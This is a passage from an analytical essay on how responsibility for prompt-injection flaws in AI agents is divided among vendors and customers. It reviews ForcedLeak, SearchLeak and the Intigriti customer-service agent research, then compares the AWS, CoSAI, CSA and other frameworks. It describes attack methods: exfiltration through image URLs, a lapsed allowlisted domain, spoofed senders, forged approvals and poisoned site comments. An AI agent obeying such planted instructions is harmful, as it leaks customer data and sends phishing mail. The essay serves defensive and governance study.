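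Other Copilot flaws reported in 2026 required the victim to click a link. The best documented is SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in June. The Next Web reports that one click on a genuine Microsoft address could expose emails, calendar entries and files. As with EchoLeak, the severity scores differed. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* gives Microsoft's score as 6.5 and the National Vulnerability Database's as 7.5, because only Microsoft counted the click as a mitigating factor. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers, as it did for CoSnitch, which TechRadar reported in August.

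By the time of ReLeak, customers had an external-email block that they had lacked in 2025. If the block works as Microsoft describes, it should have kept an outsider's email out of Copilot's answers, although an attacker using a hijacked internal account would have got around it. A firm that knows about the block and leaves it off now shares some responsibility, but the feature is in preview and off by default, so it is a weak basis for shifting much of the blame to customers.

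The block also works only if Microsoft's code enforces it. People Matters reports that Copilot had summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though customers had correctly set their data protection policies to prevent this. Microsoft acknowledged the bug and fixed it.

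## Customer-service agents open to strangers

A company can hide outside email from Copilot and still find it useful, because much of Copilot's work concerns internal files. The same setting would defeat the purpose of a customer-service agent, which has to deal with strangers, and a fixed recipient allowlist doesn't suit it either. The company therefore depends heavily on limiting where the agent's output can go and checking who is asking. ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agents, shows how the output limits can fail, and research published by the security company Intigriti in 2026 shows how the identity checks can fail.

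### ForcedLeak and the public form

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their contacts, sales and correspondence. Its Agentforce product lets them build agents that work with those records. In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw that could have let a stranger extract CRM data by filling in a form on a company's website. Noma named it ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of the disclosure on a security forum.

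The form is part of Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves each entry in the CRM as a "lead", or potential customer. Companies use it at trade shows and in marketing campaigns. Noma switched the feature on for its test. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the flaw affected only organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled.

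A malicious entry sat inactive in the database until an employee asked the agent to look up that lead, answer the person's questions and draft a reply. The agent then read the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters, and followed the stranger's instructions along with the employee's. It collected the email addresses of other leads and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. As in EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent out the data when it tried to load the image.

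Noma lists "predictable employee queries" among the things that contributed to the flaw. That accurately describes the attack, but blaming the employee would be unfair, because they were using the product for what it was sold to do. Training wouldn't have helped much unless it taught staff to read every lead before asking the agent about it, which would remove much of the reason to have the agent.

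Noma also tested whether the agent would answer questions unrelated to sales by asking what colour red and yellow make. The agent replied "Orange". Noma took this as a sign that the agent's limits were too loose. Dataconomy goes further, saying the reply showed that the agent would process arbitrary instructions. The reply seems like weak evidence, because the question was harmless and came from an authorised user. An agent that refused to discuss colours might still have followed an instruction about leads, since handling leads is its job.

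The demonstration extracted leads' email addresses. Noma says an attacker could also have taken sales forecasts, internal communications and years of customer records. This is plausible, but the exposure depended on what each company let its agent read. Noma also had a commercial interest in how serious the risk appeared. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for a product that secures AI agents.

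### The domain that nobody renewed

Like Microsoft, Salesforce restricted where the employee's browser could load images from, using a list called a Content Security Policy. The list had 22 entries for outside and Salesforce domains, and one domain's registration had lapsed. Noma bought that domain for $5. The browser then let the data through to Noma's server because the domain was on the list.

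The browser enforced the policy correctly. But a domain is put on such a list because of who controls it, and registrations expire, so somebody has to keep checking that it still belongs to the same owner. Salesforce was the obvious party to do this, because it wrote the list and the domain carried its name. A customer could in principle have read the policy in its own browser, looked up all the domains, found the one for sale and even bought it. But no customer had any reason to audit Salesforce's domain registrations, and a sensible division of work wouldn't require customers to do so.

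Stale or ownerless names cause problems elsewhere too. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) mentions researchers who scanned 6,214 corporate domains and found 120 published documentation files that pointed to software package names nobody owned. The researchers registered some of the names, and within an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had installed one of the packages.

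### What Salesforce repaired and what it handed over

Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce took back the domain, and on 8 September it began blocking Agentforce from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* quotes a statement in which Salesforce says its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs" and calls prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". Salesforce was careful to claim only that it had restricted where agents can send output, and did not claim that the model now ignores instructions from strangers.

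Recovering the expired domain alone would probably not have been enough, because the old list also approved Amazon's cloud domain. Anyone can rent space there, so an attacker may not have needed an expired domain. The invoice firm's entry for postbox.example has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

The new restriction also required customers to act. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the change was mandatory, and administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. If a company adds the website for its spring trade show, then lets the domain registration lapse the following year but leaves the entry active, it recreates the conditions for ForcedLeak through an entry it added itself. Salesforce lets administrators deactivate an entry without deleting it, so the company could deactivate the trade-show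 entry when the campaign ends.

Noma also told customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries. That was good advice, because a malicious entry from June would still have been in the database in September. Noma's advice to detect prompt injection in every field that outsiders can fill in is harder to follow, because classifiers did poorly on emails written to look like ordinary business.

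The customer turned on the form, connected an agent to the leads and decided which records the agent could read. Salesforce built the agent platform and maintained the list of approved image sources. Salesforce's training material divides responsibility similarly. It assigns an agent's written guardrails to the customer's administrator, with sign-off from the customer's leadership, and describes the "Einstein Trust Layer" as security built into the platform. Even a customer with excellent guardrails would still have relied on Salesforce to renew a domain name.

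| Failed control | Owner | Who could detect the failure | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of text from the public form | The customer for the form; Salesforce for any screening built into the agent | The customer, by reading its leads | Either, but only partly |
| Keeping a lead's text from directing the agent | Salesforce | Salesforce or the customer, by testing with a hostile entry | Salesforce; the customer could limit the damage by narrowing the agent's access |
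| List of approved image sources | Salesforce | Salesforce, by tracking registrations; anyone who looked up the domain | Salesforce |

### How a stranger can send the company's mail

ForcedLeak took data out of a company. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) shows how a stranger can also make a company send email to somebody else. It describes research by Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, where companies pay people who find and report flaws in their systems. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, tested AI customer-service agents and presented the results at the DEF CON 34 security conference.

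Many chatbots offer to email visitors a copy of the conversation. The company's own system sends the transcript to whatever address the visitor enters, so a stranger can use it to email someone else a message that the stranger half wrote. According to Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, most security teams would classify this on its own as "informative", meaning it needs no urgent fix.

The problem becomes more serious when the agent also accepts email. In one case, visitors could continue a chat by replying to the transcript, and the agent identified them by the "From" line of their message. Senders can put any address there, which is called spoofing. De Ceukelaire wrote to the agent under another person's address and included a simple instruction. The agent then sent that person a phishing email from the company's real support address. Heaton points out that such an email looks as trustworthy as the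 company's other mail because it does come from the company.

Heaton separates this problem from prompt injection, arguing that a chatbot immune to injection could still be misused if nobody checks who is asking. He is right about the identity check, which ordinary code can perform and a company can test. But the phishing email depended on both failures, because the instruction in the chat determined what the agent wrote. A list of approved recipients wouldn't have helped if the victim was a real customer.

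The danger grows with what the agent can do. Some agents can change a customer's profile, read out billing statements or move money. In some instances the researchers could also get a copy of the agent's reply to the person they were impersonating and read that person's confidential data.

### Why checking the sender is harder than it looks

An email can carry several sender addresses for different purposes, so the spam filter's check of the sending server may not verify the address the agent uses. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a mismatch in which the mail system verified one address, the agent used a second to choose the customer account, and the reply went back to the attacker. Each program worked correctly on its own, but nobody had made sure they used the same address. The remedy is to pass the verified address to the agent's code and use only that address to find the account.

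Even a verified address doesn't prove that its owner meant what the message says. An automatic out-of-office reply, for example, comes from the right mailbox and passes the mail system's checks, but it can repeat a stranger's words. An agent may mistake those words for a customer's request and act on them. This is a good reason not to accept email alone as permission to move money or change an account.

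Asking for a one-time code is better, but developers can implement it badly. One agent required an emailed code before changing a phone number and limited the number of guesses. But it counted guesses separately for each spelling of the same email address, so an attacker could get three more tries by changing the spelling. Some companies also keep a separate count for their telephone line. The limit should apply to the customer's account, regardless of how the person spells the address or contacts the company.

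Human approval didn't reliably close these gaps. In one example, an attacker wrote a fake approval in an email and made it look like a quoted reply from support staff. The support software displayed the quote as a genuine message from a colleague, and the agent issued a $4,200 refund. In another, the email contained two versions of its text, and the employee saw a harmless one while the agent read the other. Even an attentive employee can approve the wrong thing in that situation. Only the software's developer can fix this, by showing staff the text that the agent actually used.

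Agents can also trust too much of the company's own website. Many answer questions using pages collected automatically from the company's own domain, and those pages may include comments by the public. The researchers posted a comment about a fake promotional code, and the agent could then cite the code to customers as if it came from the company.

### Who paid, and what they fixed

De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in bounties from a few weekends of this work. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name the companies that paid, break the total down by flaw or say which flaws were repaired. The companies whose agents De Ceukelaire tested probably paid, as is usual in bounty programmes, but a chatbot provider could have paid for a flaw in its product. The only response they report came from Google's Chrome bounty programme, which marked a related flaw in Chrome's AI writing assistant "Won't Fix".

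The total is decent evidence that somebody considered some of the findings real. It doesn't show that anyone fixed them, or that any of the money was related to the transcript feature. Intigriti also has an interest in publicising bug bounties, and its account ends by inviting readers to join its programmes.

A similar test of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, is better documented. SC Media reports that a researcher named Sharbat built a customer-service agent modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. He sent it a series of emails, and it replied with the contents of a CRM database without any action by an employee. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists an $8,000 bounty for the work and gives its status as "fixed", explaining that the injection no longer works.

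That repair is narrower than Salesforce's, which restricted where the output could go. Blocking a particular piece of text still lets an attacker try different wording. Sharbat complained that these agents often have filters on what goes into the model and what comes out, but none between the model and its tools. A company that builds such an agent can avoid part of the problem by not connecting it to the whole CRM.

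The companies in the Intigriti research are anonymous, so this table bases ownership on who normally builds each part. The "builder" is the chatbot provider, or the company itself if it wrote its own software.

| Failed control | Owner | Who could detect the failure | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can receive a transcript and what it contains | The builder | The company, from its sent mail; the person who receives it | The builder; the company, if it can switch the feature off |
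| Check that the requester owns the account | The builder | The builder or the company, by sending a test message under a false address | The builder |
| Limits on what the agent can do for an emailed request | The company | The company, from its logs; the account holder, after the event | The company |
| Accurate display of messages to staff | The developer of the support software | That developer, by comparing what staff and agent see | That developer |

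### Whether leaving a default on is a choice

Heaton tells companies that if they have a chatbot, "someone made a decision about what that chatbot is allowed to do". That person may have worked for the provider. If transcripts are on by default, a small company might run the chatbot for years without anyone there thinking about the feature.

There is still a case for holding the company responsible. It benefits from the chatbot, it can read the documentation, and the provider can't know what every customer needs. But a product may have hundreds of settings, and most people will treat the default as the provider's recommendation. The provider also knows far more than the company about what can go wrong.

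It seems reasonable to say that a company chose a default if it could have found out what the setting does, including the main risk, and could have changed it without giving up the product. By this standard, no Salesforce customer chose to trust the lapsed domain. Salesforce was responsible for that decision and fixed the problem.

Responsibility for the transcript feature is less clear-cut. A company can find out that its chatbot sends email by listing everything the chatbot can do, as Heaton recommends. This takes perhaps an afternoon, so the company has little excuse for not knowing about the feature. It has a much better excuse for not knowing that the provider's identity check accepts a forged address, especially if the provider has said that it verifies customers. The company should ask how the provider verifies them, and a provider that gives a false answer should be accountable for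 the consequences.

Companies had to choose to enable Web-to-Lead, but a company might have put the form on its website years before it had an agent, when the worst a stranger could do was waste a salesperson's time. As with Hardy's compiler, the important choice came later, when the company let an agent read the entries. Salesforce supplied both features, so it was well placed to warn administrators at that point.

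Some protective settings have drawbacks, so customers may have a reason to leave them off. The security company PromptArmor says Salesforce offers prompt-injection detection as a separate setting, still in beta, and appears to train AI on the data of customers who enable it. If PromptArmor is reading the terms correctly, a company that leaves detection off may have decided that having its data used for training was the greater risk, and Salesforce couldn't fairly call that careless.

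Strict defaults make responsibility easier to trace, because a customer has to act to loosen them. Agentforce Coworker, a newer product in beta, redacts web addresses until an administrator approves them. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs as its example. Anyone can create a Google Doc, so a company that follows the example may be trusting outsiders' files as well as its own. An administrator who adds Google Docs because a link has stopped working may not realise this. The administrator chooses to add the entry, but Salesforce suggested it, and the instructions would be a good place to explain the risk.

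## How Amazon, CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance assign responsibility

When companies began moving software onto rented servers, long before they had AI agents, it wasn't clear whether the cloud provider or the customer was responsible for a given security failure. The industry settled on the "shared responsibility model". Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* explains that the provider handles security "of" the cloud, which means the infrastructure, the hardware and the software that divides a machine among many customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which means its own data, user accounts, settings and applications.

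The division depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets computing power and runs nearly everything on top of it. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the tools for building applications. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer gets a finished application and mainly decides who uses it and what data goes in. Microsoft 365 Copilot is SaaS, while the invoice firm's agent is closer to PaaS if the firm builds it on a rented model.

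SoftwareOne (2026) credits the success of the shared responsibility model to layers that were easy to separate, each with an owner and a boundary clear enough to put in a contract. It argues that agents break this framework because the agent itself is now the actor. That goes too far, since the AI model, the client and the mail service each still have an owner. But a supplier's email passes through all three, and the company whose part fails may not be the one that could most easily have prevented the harm.

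### Amazon and the comparison with SQL injection

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a platform through which customers use AI models from several companies. AWS's *Prompt injection security* applies the cloud model of shared responsibility to Bedrock. AWS secures the data centres, the network and Bedrock itself, while the responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS justifies this by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, where AWS supplies secure database engines and customers are responsible for writing applications that use them safely.

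Suppose a website lets suppliers look up their orders by name. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command that finds that supplier's orders. If the visitor types more SQL after the name, the database may run that too. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which leaves a gap in the command and supplies the name separately, so the database treats everything the visitor types as a name to search for.

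Amazon's division of responsibility is fair for SQL injection. The customer writes the application, and the well-known fix works whatever the visitor types. The customer can therefore fulfill its duty, as Porter and colleagues' test requires.

In December 2025, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre called the comparison "dangerous" for prompt injection, because a language model has no such gap to fill. He advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead, and to consider not using a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warned them about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

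Some of Amazon's advice does little to stop malicious instructions in messages. AWS tells customers to remove or escape special characters, which can stop text from being run as part of a database command, but a malicious sentence in an invoice doesn't need special characters. AWS also recommends parameterised queries, which would protect the firm's order database but wouldn't change how the model reads the email. Its advice to test regularly and grant as few privileges as possible is much better suited to agents.

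AWS also lets customers attach a filter called a Guardrail, or turn on a preliminary step in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe. The invoice firm would need to check that these defences also examine emails fetched by a tool, which may not count as user input. The firm is accountable for turning on the defences it needs. But Amazon should be accountable for whether the filter works as described, because Amazon builds it, and the phrase "the customer is responsible" omits this.

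The history of SQL injection also supports Amazon's position less than it seems. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few sites had dealt with the risk. A decade of leaks then led to "better defaults and better approaches", and the flaw is now rare in websites. Toolmakers usually set the defaults. If prompt injection follows the same course, much of the improvement will have to come from companies like Amazon, even if their customers remain responsible for the applications.

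### What AI vendors accept as their problem

Other companies, like Amazon, limit their responsibility mostly to their own product. In a Security Boulevard article, a writer whose company found flaws in several AI tools reports that vendors almost universally replied, "It's not our problem." The vendors accepted responsibility for the model and treated prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error as out of scope. The article doesn't name the vendors or quote their full replies, so it's hard to tell how fair this account is.

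A dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions is better documented. These add-ons connect Anthropic's desktop application to other software. In February 2026, the security firm LayerX reported that text in a single Google Calendar event could lead Claude to run code on the user's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the flaw had a severity score of 10 out of 10 and could affect more than 10,000 users. LayerX said that Anthropic had "decided not to fix it at this time".

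CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. The dispute was over whether vendors must ship a secure product or customers' security chiefs must change the settings. According to AllMind AI's summary of the story, Anthropic argued in its defence that users have to install the extensions and grant the permissions deliberately. Geordie AI, a security company, confirms that the default installation can't execute code, but says the extensions run with all the user's privileges and without a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a program can access.

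The user chose to connect a calendar, which strangers can write to by sending invitations, and a tool that can run code, but someone who adds them months apart may never think about what they can do together. Anthropic designed the application and runs the marketplace that distributes both extensions, so it was in a much better position to add a sandbox or warn about the combination. LayerX's Roy Paz, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability*, said the case showed the need for a shared responsibility model for AI.

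Microsoft has a more precise rule for what counts as a flaw. Its bounty programme for AI products excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft dismissed a researcher's findings about Copilot because the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorised access to data. The rule doesn't exclude EchoLeak, because an outsider's email could expose an employee's files. The rule helps decide which reports Microsoft should treat as security flaws, but it doesn't settle which of a customer's mistakes Microsoft should have prevented.

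Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. It doesn't name an owner for each, although Backslash Security, a security company, says the division gives the four layers "clear ownership". Anthropic says it trains the model to recognise injections, monitors traffic to block attacks and has outside testers attack its systems. It asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. Beyond that, it says security depends on "choices made by every party involved".

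Assigning each part a fixed owner wouldn't work, because the supplier of a part can vary. Anthropic supplies much of the harness in Claude Code, but the invoice firm has to supply its own if it writes its own client. Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, *Zero risk isn't the job*, says their task is to make the risk of agents "legible and bounded". The invoice firm can bound its agent's risk with an allowlist, but it can't make the model's weaknesses legible unless the provider reports them honestly.

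### CoSAI's five layers

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) offers a more complete division. It was written by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, and CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May. CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers and each layer into components, and wants "exactly one accountable party per component". Other parties may do some of the work, but the accountable party must answer for the result. This rule is meant to end the cycle in which a model provider blames the customer's configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application's developers blame the model.

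| CoSAI's layer | Accountable parties CoSAI lists | Likely party in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage: rules, training and acceptable risk | The organisation using the system | The firm |
| Information: which data the system can use | The organisation and the model provider | The firm for its order records; the model provider for training data |
| Application: the client, its tools and its safeguards | The application developer and the provider of the agent platform | The firm, if it wrote the client |
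| Platform: the service that runs the model | The platform provider and the model provider | The company hosting the model |
| Model: its design, training and documentation | The model provider | The model provider |

CoSAI demonstrates the framework with a prompt injection that gets past a customer-facing chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. It divides accountability four ways:

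- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping one customer's processes apart from another's.
- The application developer answers for safeguards, checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation using the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a plan for incidents.

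This split is much better than Amazon's answer because it includes the model provider. The organisation also can't blame the model if its chatbot had access to a database it never needed.

One company can hold more than one of the four roles. If the invoice firm writes its own client, it has both the developer's duties and the organisation's. Under the same split, responsibility for EchoLeak would fall mostly to Microsoft, which built the application and ran the platform. Buying a finished product relieves the customer of many duties, and a firm that replaces the product with its own agent may take them on without noticing. The mailbox provider is harder to place because it doesn't supply the model or run the agent, and CoSAI's list of eight roles has no obvious place for a company that only receives and sends the agent's mail.

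CoSAI also doesn't keep to its own rule about one accountable party. For highly autonomous agents, it says the agent platform's provider and the application developer have "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. Its overview table contradicts itself too. For IaaS, the table marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer and no default controls from the provider, while "provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer. A firm using the framework should rely on the detailed lists rather than the table.

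### A stranger's email has no row

CoSAI has another table that seems made for the invoice agent. It shows who is accountable for each type of text that reaches a model under the three cloud arrangements:

| Type of text | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt (the agent instructions) | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
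| Prompts for planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agent platform's provider | Application developer |
| The model's built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

CoSAI's table has no row for an email from a stranger. The closest match is retrieved documents, because the client fetches the email and adds it to the model's context. For a SaaS product, that row makes the application developer accountable, which fits EchoLeak. Counting the email as user input, which CoSAI describes as a "raw query/data", would make the customer accountable in every case. But the sender isn't the agent's user, and injection works because the agent treats the sender's words as the user's.

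For PaaS, the entry in CoSAI's table is "shared", with no explanation of how to divide accountability. CoSAI lists Bedrock as an example of PaaS, so if the invoice firm builds its agent there, accountability for a supplier's email is "shared" under CoSAI's table but entirely the firm's under Amazon's policy. CoSAI notes that AWS hadn't published a responsibility model specifically for AI, so it had none to reconcile with its table.

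CoSAI says the table identifies the person responsible for the "state" of each input. That makes sense for the agent instructions, which the firm writes, and for a company handbook, which someone at the firm keeps up to date. But the firm and its providers don't control the state of a stranger's email, only how they handle it, so a row for external messages would have to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The mailbox provider would be responsible for the sender checks it promises, the client's developer for keeping the email labelled as outside text, and the firm for what the agent can do after reading it.

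CoSAI's framework assigns accountability for an agent's behaviour according to its level of autonomy. It defines six levels, from L0, where software only provides information, to L5, where an agent makes decisions across different areas and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or organisation is primarily accountable. Accountability shifts to the application developer at L2, where a person approves the agent's plans, and L3, where a person monitors its work. At L4 and L5, the agent platform's provider shares that accountability.

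If a clerk approves every reply, the invoice agent is at about L2. If the firm lets the agent send replies on its own and has a person handle only exceptions, the agent is at L4. So when the firm turns off approval to save the clerk's time, the platform's provider takes on some of the accountability, even though it did not make that decision and may not know about it.

This makes some sense, because once nobody checks the replies, more depends on the software's own limits. CoSAI also keeps the organisation accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and escalation rules. But the firm chose to remove the clerk, and the provider should share the consequences only if it offered the agent for unsupervised use. The levels also don't fit an agent that sends queries on its own but needs approval for confirmations, because it is at two levels at once.

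CoSAI requires every autonomous agent to have a way for people to intervene immediately. In its example table, the target for halting an agent after a safety violation is about ten seconds. This could stop an agent from sending more emails, but it wouldn't recall the one that caused the alarm.

CoSAI says its framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and an organisation's own policies. CoSAI advises companies to cover both in their contracts with each supplier. If Harlow's prices leak, the firm can use the framework to work out which control failed, but Harlow can't use it to claim compensation.

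### An owner who can't pass on accountability

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), another industry body, already had a list of 247 control objectives for AI, divided among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the orchestration service provider, the application provider and the customer. In June 2026, it extended this to agents in its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*. The model maps the roles onto a ten-layer design for agents and identifies responsibility gaps that the older list didn't cover, such as those that appear when one agent delegates work to another.

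Its most distinctive idea is an "Agent Owner" who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". In the invoice example, the firm is the natural owner because it put the agent to work and benefits from it. The firm could pay AgentMail to enforce its allowlist, or pay another company to build and run the client, but it would still be accountable for every email the agent sent. If the agent handed part of its work to a second agent, the CSA's accountability chains would trace the actions back to the owner.

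Having a single owner is simpler for outsiders than CoSAI's approach, because no one can send them from one company to the next. Harlow, for example, doesn't know which company hosts the model or wrote the client, and shouldn't have to find out before it can complain.

EchoLeak illustrates the weakness. If each customer had been the Agent Owner of its Copilot, it would have been accountable for leaks through a flaw in the link filter that it couldn't see or repair. It could still have told the people affected, limited further damage and demanded an explanation from Microsoft. It is reasonable to make the Agent Owner answer to outsiders, as long as this doesn't excuse the provider from fixing its product.

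On this reading, the two frameworks are compatible because the firm answers to Harlow for everything the agent did, and each provider answers to the firm for its own component. The CSA's framework is voluntary, so its term "non-delegable" doesn't by itself give Harlow a legal claim against the firm.

### The party who can prevent harm or the party who accepts the input

These frameworks assign duties to roles that new products often don't fit. When no row of the table applies, a more general principle can help. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose assigning responsibility to the party "best positioned to prevent, monitor, or control the relevant risk". Their paper is mostly about whether an online platform can refuse access to an agent that a user has authorised to operate an account. They say their economic model "does not derive a unique liability rule", so the principle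 is a suggestion rather than a result of the model.

The model does give a good reason for it, though. A company that sells agents pays to make them safer, but some of the benefit goes to other people who would otherwise have been harmed, so the company will tend to spend too little on safety. Making it responsible for harm it could have prevented gives it a reason to spend more.

Zhang and Xu suggest that, for agents that operate accounts, the agent's provider would be responsible if the agent exceeded its authorised scope, if required logs were missing or if the provider made misleading claims about compliance. The platform would be responsible for negligence in basic authentication and interface security. The account holder would be responsible only for deliberate or knowing misconduct, such as giving fraudulent instructions or overriding a required warning. This leaves out the most likely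 customer mistake. A firm that carelessly approves the whole of postbox.example hasn't deliberately done anything wrong, but it is the party best placed to fix its own list.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies Promise Theory, which studies cooperation between independent parts that can each make promises only about their own behaviour. Burgess takes from this theory the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. He compares it to throwing a ball, where the catcher decides whether to catch it.

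Burgess uses "AI agent" to mean the program that coordinates the work, which is the client in the invoice example. The client is responsible for accepting the supplier's email and passing it on, and the model is responsible for accepting the client's prompt and responding to it. The client is then responsible for acting on the response, however inappropriate, because it could have refused. The mail service is responsible for allowing the client's request to send. Burgess gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain.

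This is good advice for designing an agent. If each part must have a reason to accept its input, the client can't carry out the model's output automatically, and someone has to write code that blocks messages to unknown addresses, as the send wrapper does. Burgess also says the agent is responsible for fixing any problems involving third parties, so Harlow wouldn't have to bear the loss just because the firm's email reached it last.

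The Downstream Principle is less convincing as a way to assign blame, because someone who accepts an input may be unable to tell that it's dangerous. An employee who asked Copilot a question accepted its answer, but couldn't have known that an image in the answer would carry data to a stranger. Burgess partly addresses this by holding the provider responsible for "serious bugs", even after a user has agreed to terms that make the user responsible for safe use. He also says that evidence of negligence in what a party offered or accepted could shift the blame. These exceptions largely decide the hard cases, and they depend on what each party could reasonably have prevented.

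The two principles often agree. For example, the firm is best placed to correct its allowlist, and its client is also the component that accepts the model's request to send. They differ more over ForcedLeak, where customers accepted Salesforce's list of approved sites but only Salesforce could be expected to renew the lapsed domain. In that case, it is better to assign responsibility to the party most able to prevent the harm, which was Salesforce.

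The "best positioned" principle doesn't settle how to divide the blame when more than one party may have been well placed to act. When a criminal uses Northgate's hijacked mailbox to get Harlow's prices, Northgate could have protected its mailbox better, the firm could have blocked access to Harlow's records, and the client's developer could have added data-flow tracking. The principle could also reward a provider for staying ignorant, because a company that never looks at an agent's tool calls can say that it was in no position to monitor them.

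Both problems become smaller if responsibility depends on what each party could reasonably have done, including checks it chose not to build. For the hijacked mailbox, the firm would then bear most of the responsibility for the leak, since it didn't need to give the agent Harlow's records while the agent was answering Northgate. Northgate would still be responsible for its mailbox. Amazon would be responsible for its filter even if it said that injection was the customer's responsibility, but not for a firm's decision to let an agent approve invoices.

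### The records that show which control failed

Whichever principle the parties choose, they need a record of what happened. CoSAI wants agents to record their identity and session, the details of every tool call, messages between agents, human interventions and attempts to cross a boundary. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Zhang and Xu would also record the authorisation in force, the time of each action and any confirmation by the user.

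These lists were written for different kinds of systems, so the firm has to decide which records each party keeps. For a case in which Harlow's prices have reached a stranger, the table assigns each record to the party that can most easily keep it.

| Party | Records to keep | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, through its client | The model's full input and output; each tool call; each allowlist decision | Whether an email contained the instruction, and whether the client checked the recipient |
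| The firm, as the author of the settings | Dated versions of the agent instructions, allowlist and permissions | Whether the stranger's address was allowed at the time |
| The firm, if a clerk approved the email | The decision and the exact preview the clerk saw | Whether the clerk missed the prices or the software hid them |
| The mailbox provider | Sender checks, rules applied to the outgoing email, and its delivery | Whether the provider failed to apply a rule the firm had set |
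| The model provider or platform | The model version, the safeguards in use and any filter result | Whether a promised safeguard was on, and whether it flagged the email |
| The client's developer | Software versions and changes | Whether an update broke or removed a check |

The records are more useful together than separately. If the allowlist included the stranger's address, the fault is in the firm's own list. If it didn't, but the client's log shows that the check approved the address anyway, the code has a bug. If the mailbox provider delivered the email but the client has no record of checking it, the email probably left by another route, such as a mail program with its own password.

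Timing can also cause disputes. Burgess points out that it's difficult to order events from several independent sources. If the firm changed its allowlist around the time the email left, a two-minute clock error could shift the blame. A shared identifier for the email, the model request and the send request would help the companies match their logs without relying only on timestamps.

The records can also help prevent leaks. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to perfect an attack, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. If the wrapper blocks three messages to unknown addresses in an hour, someone at the firm should read the emails that came before them. If nobody checks the log until Harlow complains, it can still help assign responsibility, but it will be too late to prevent the leak.

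CoSAI's list includes the model's reasoning "if available", which deserves less weight than the other items. The model writes this reasoning after reading the email that may have misled it, so the email could have influenced the reasoning too. The tool call and the model's input are better evidence.

Full logs also create a new store of private data, including other suppliers' prices and correspondence. CoSAI notes that an agent's session history may count as a record under data regulations. It makes the organisation responsible for deciding how long to keep these logs, and the platform provider responsible for supplying the controls to do so. The firm should restrict who can read the logs and shouldn't give the agent access to them. Otherwise, an attacker could use the agent to steal data from the logs that the agent can no longer get from the order records.

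CoSAI also asks for evidence, before any incident, that controls work. It calls for quarterly tests of the ways people can intervene in L2 and L3 agents, and for tests of the emergency stop on L4 and L5 agents every month or after each deployment. It tells customers to ask model providers for the results of attack tests, and platform providers for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how security controls operated over a period. These documents help a firm choose a supplier, but they can't show whether the allowlist check ran at 10:42 on the day of the leak.

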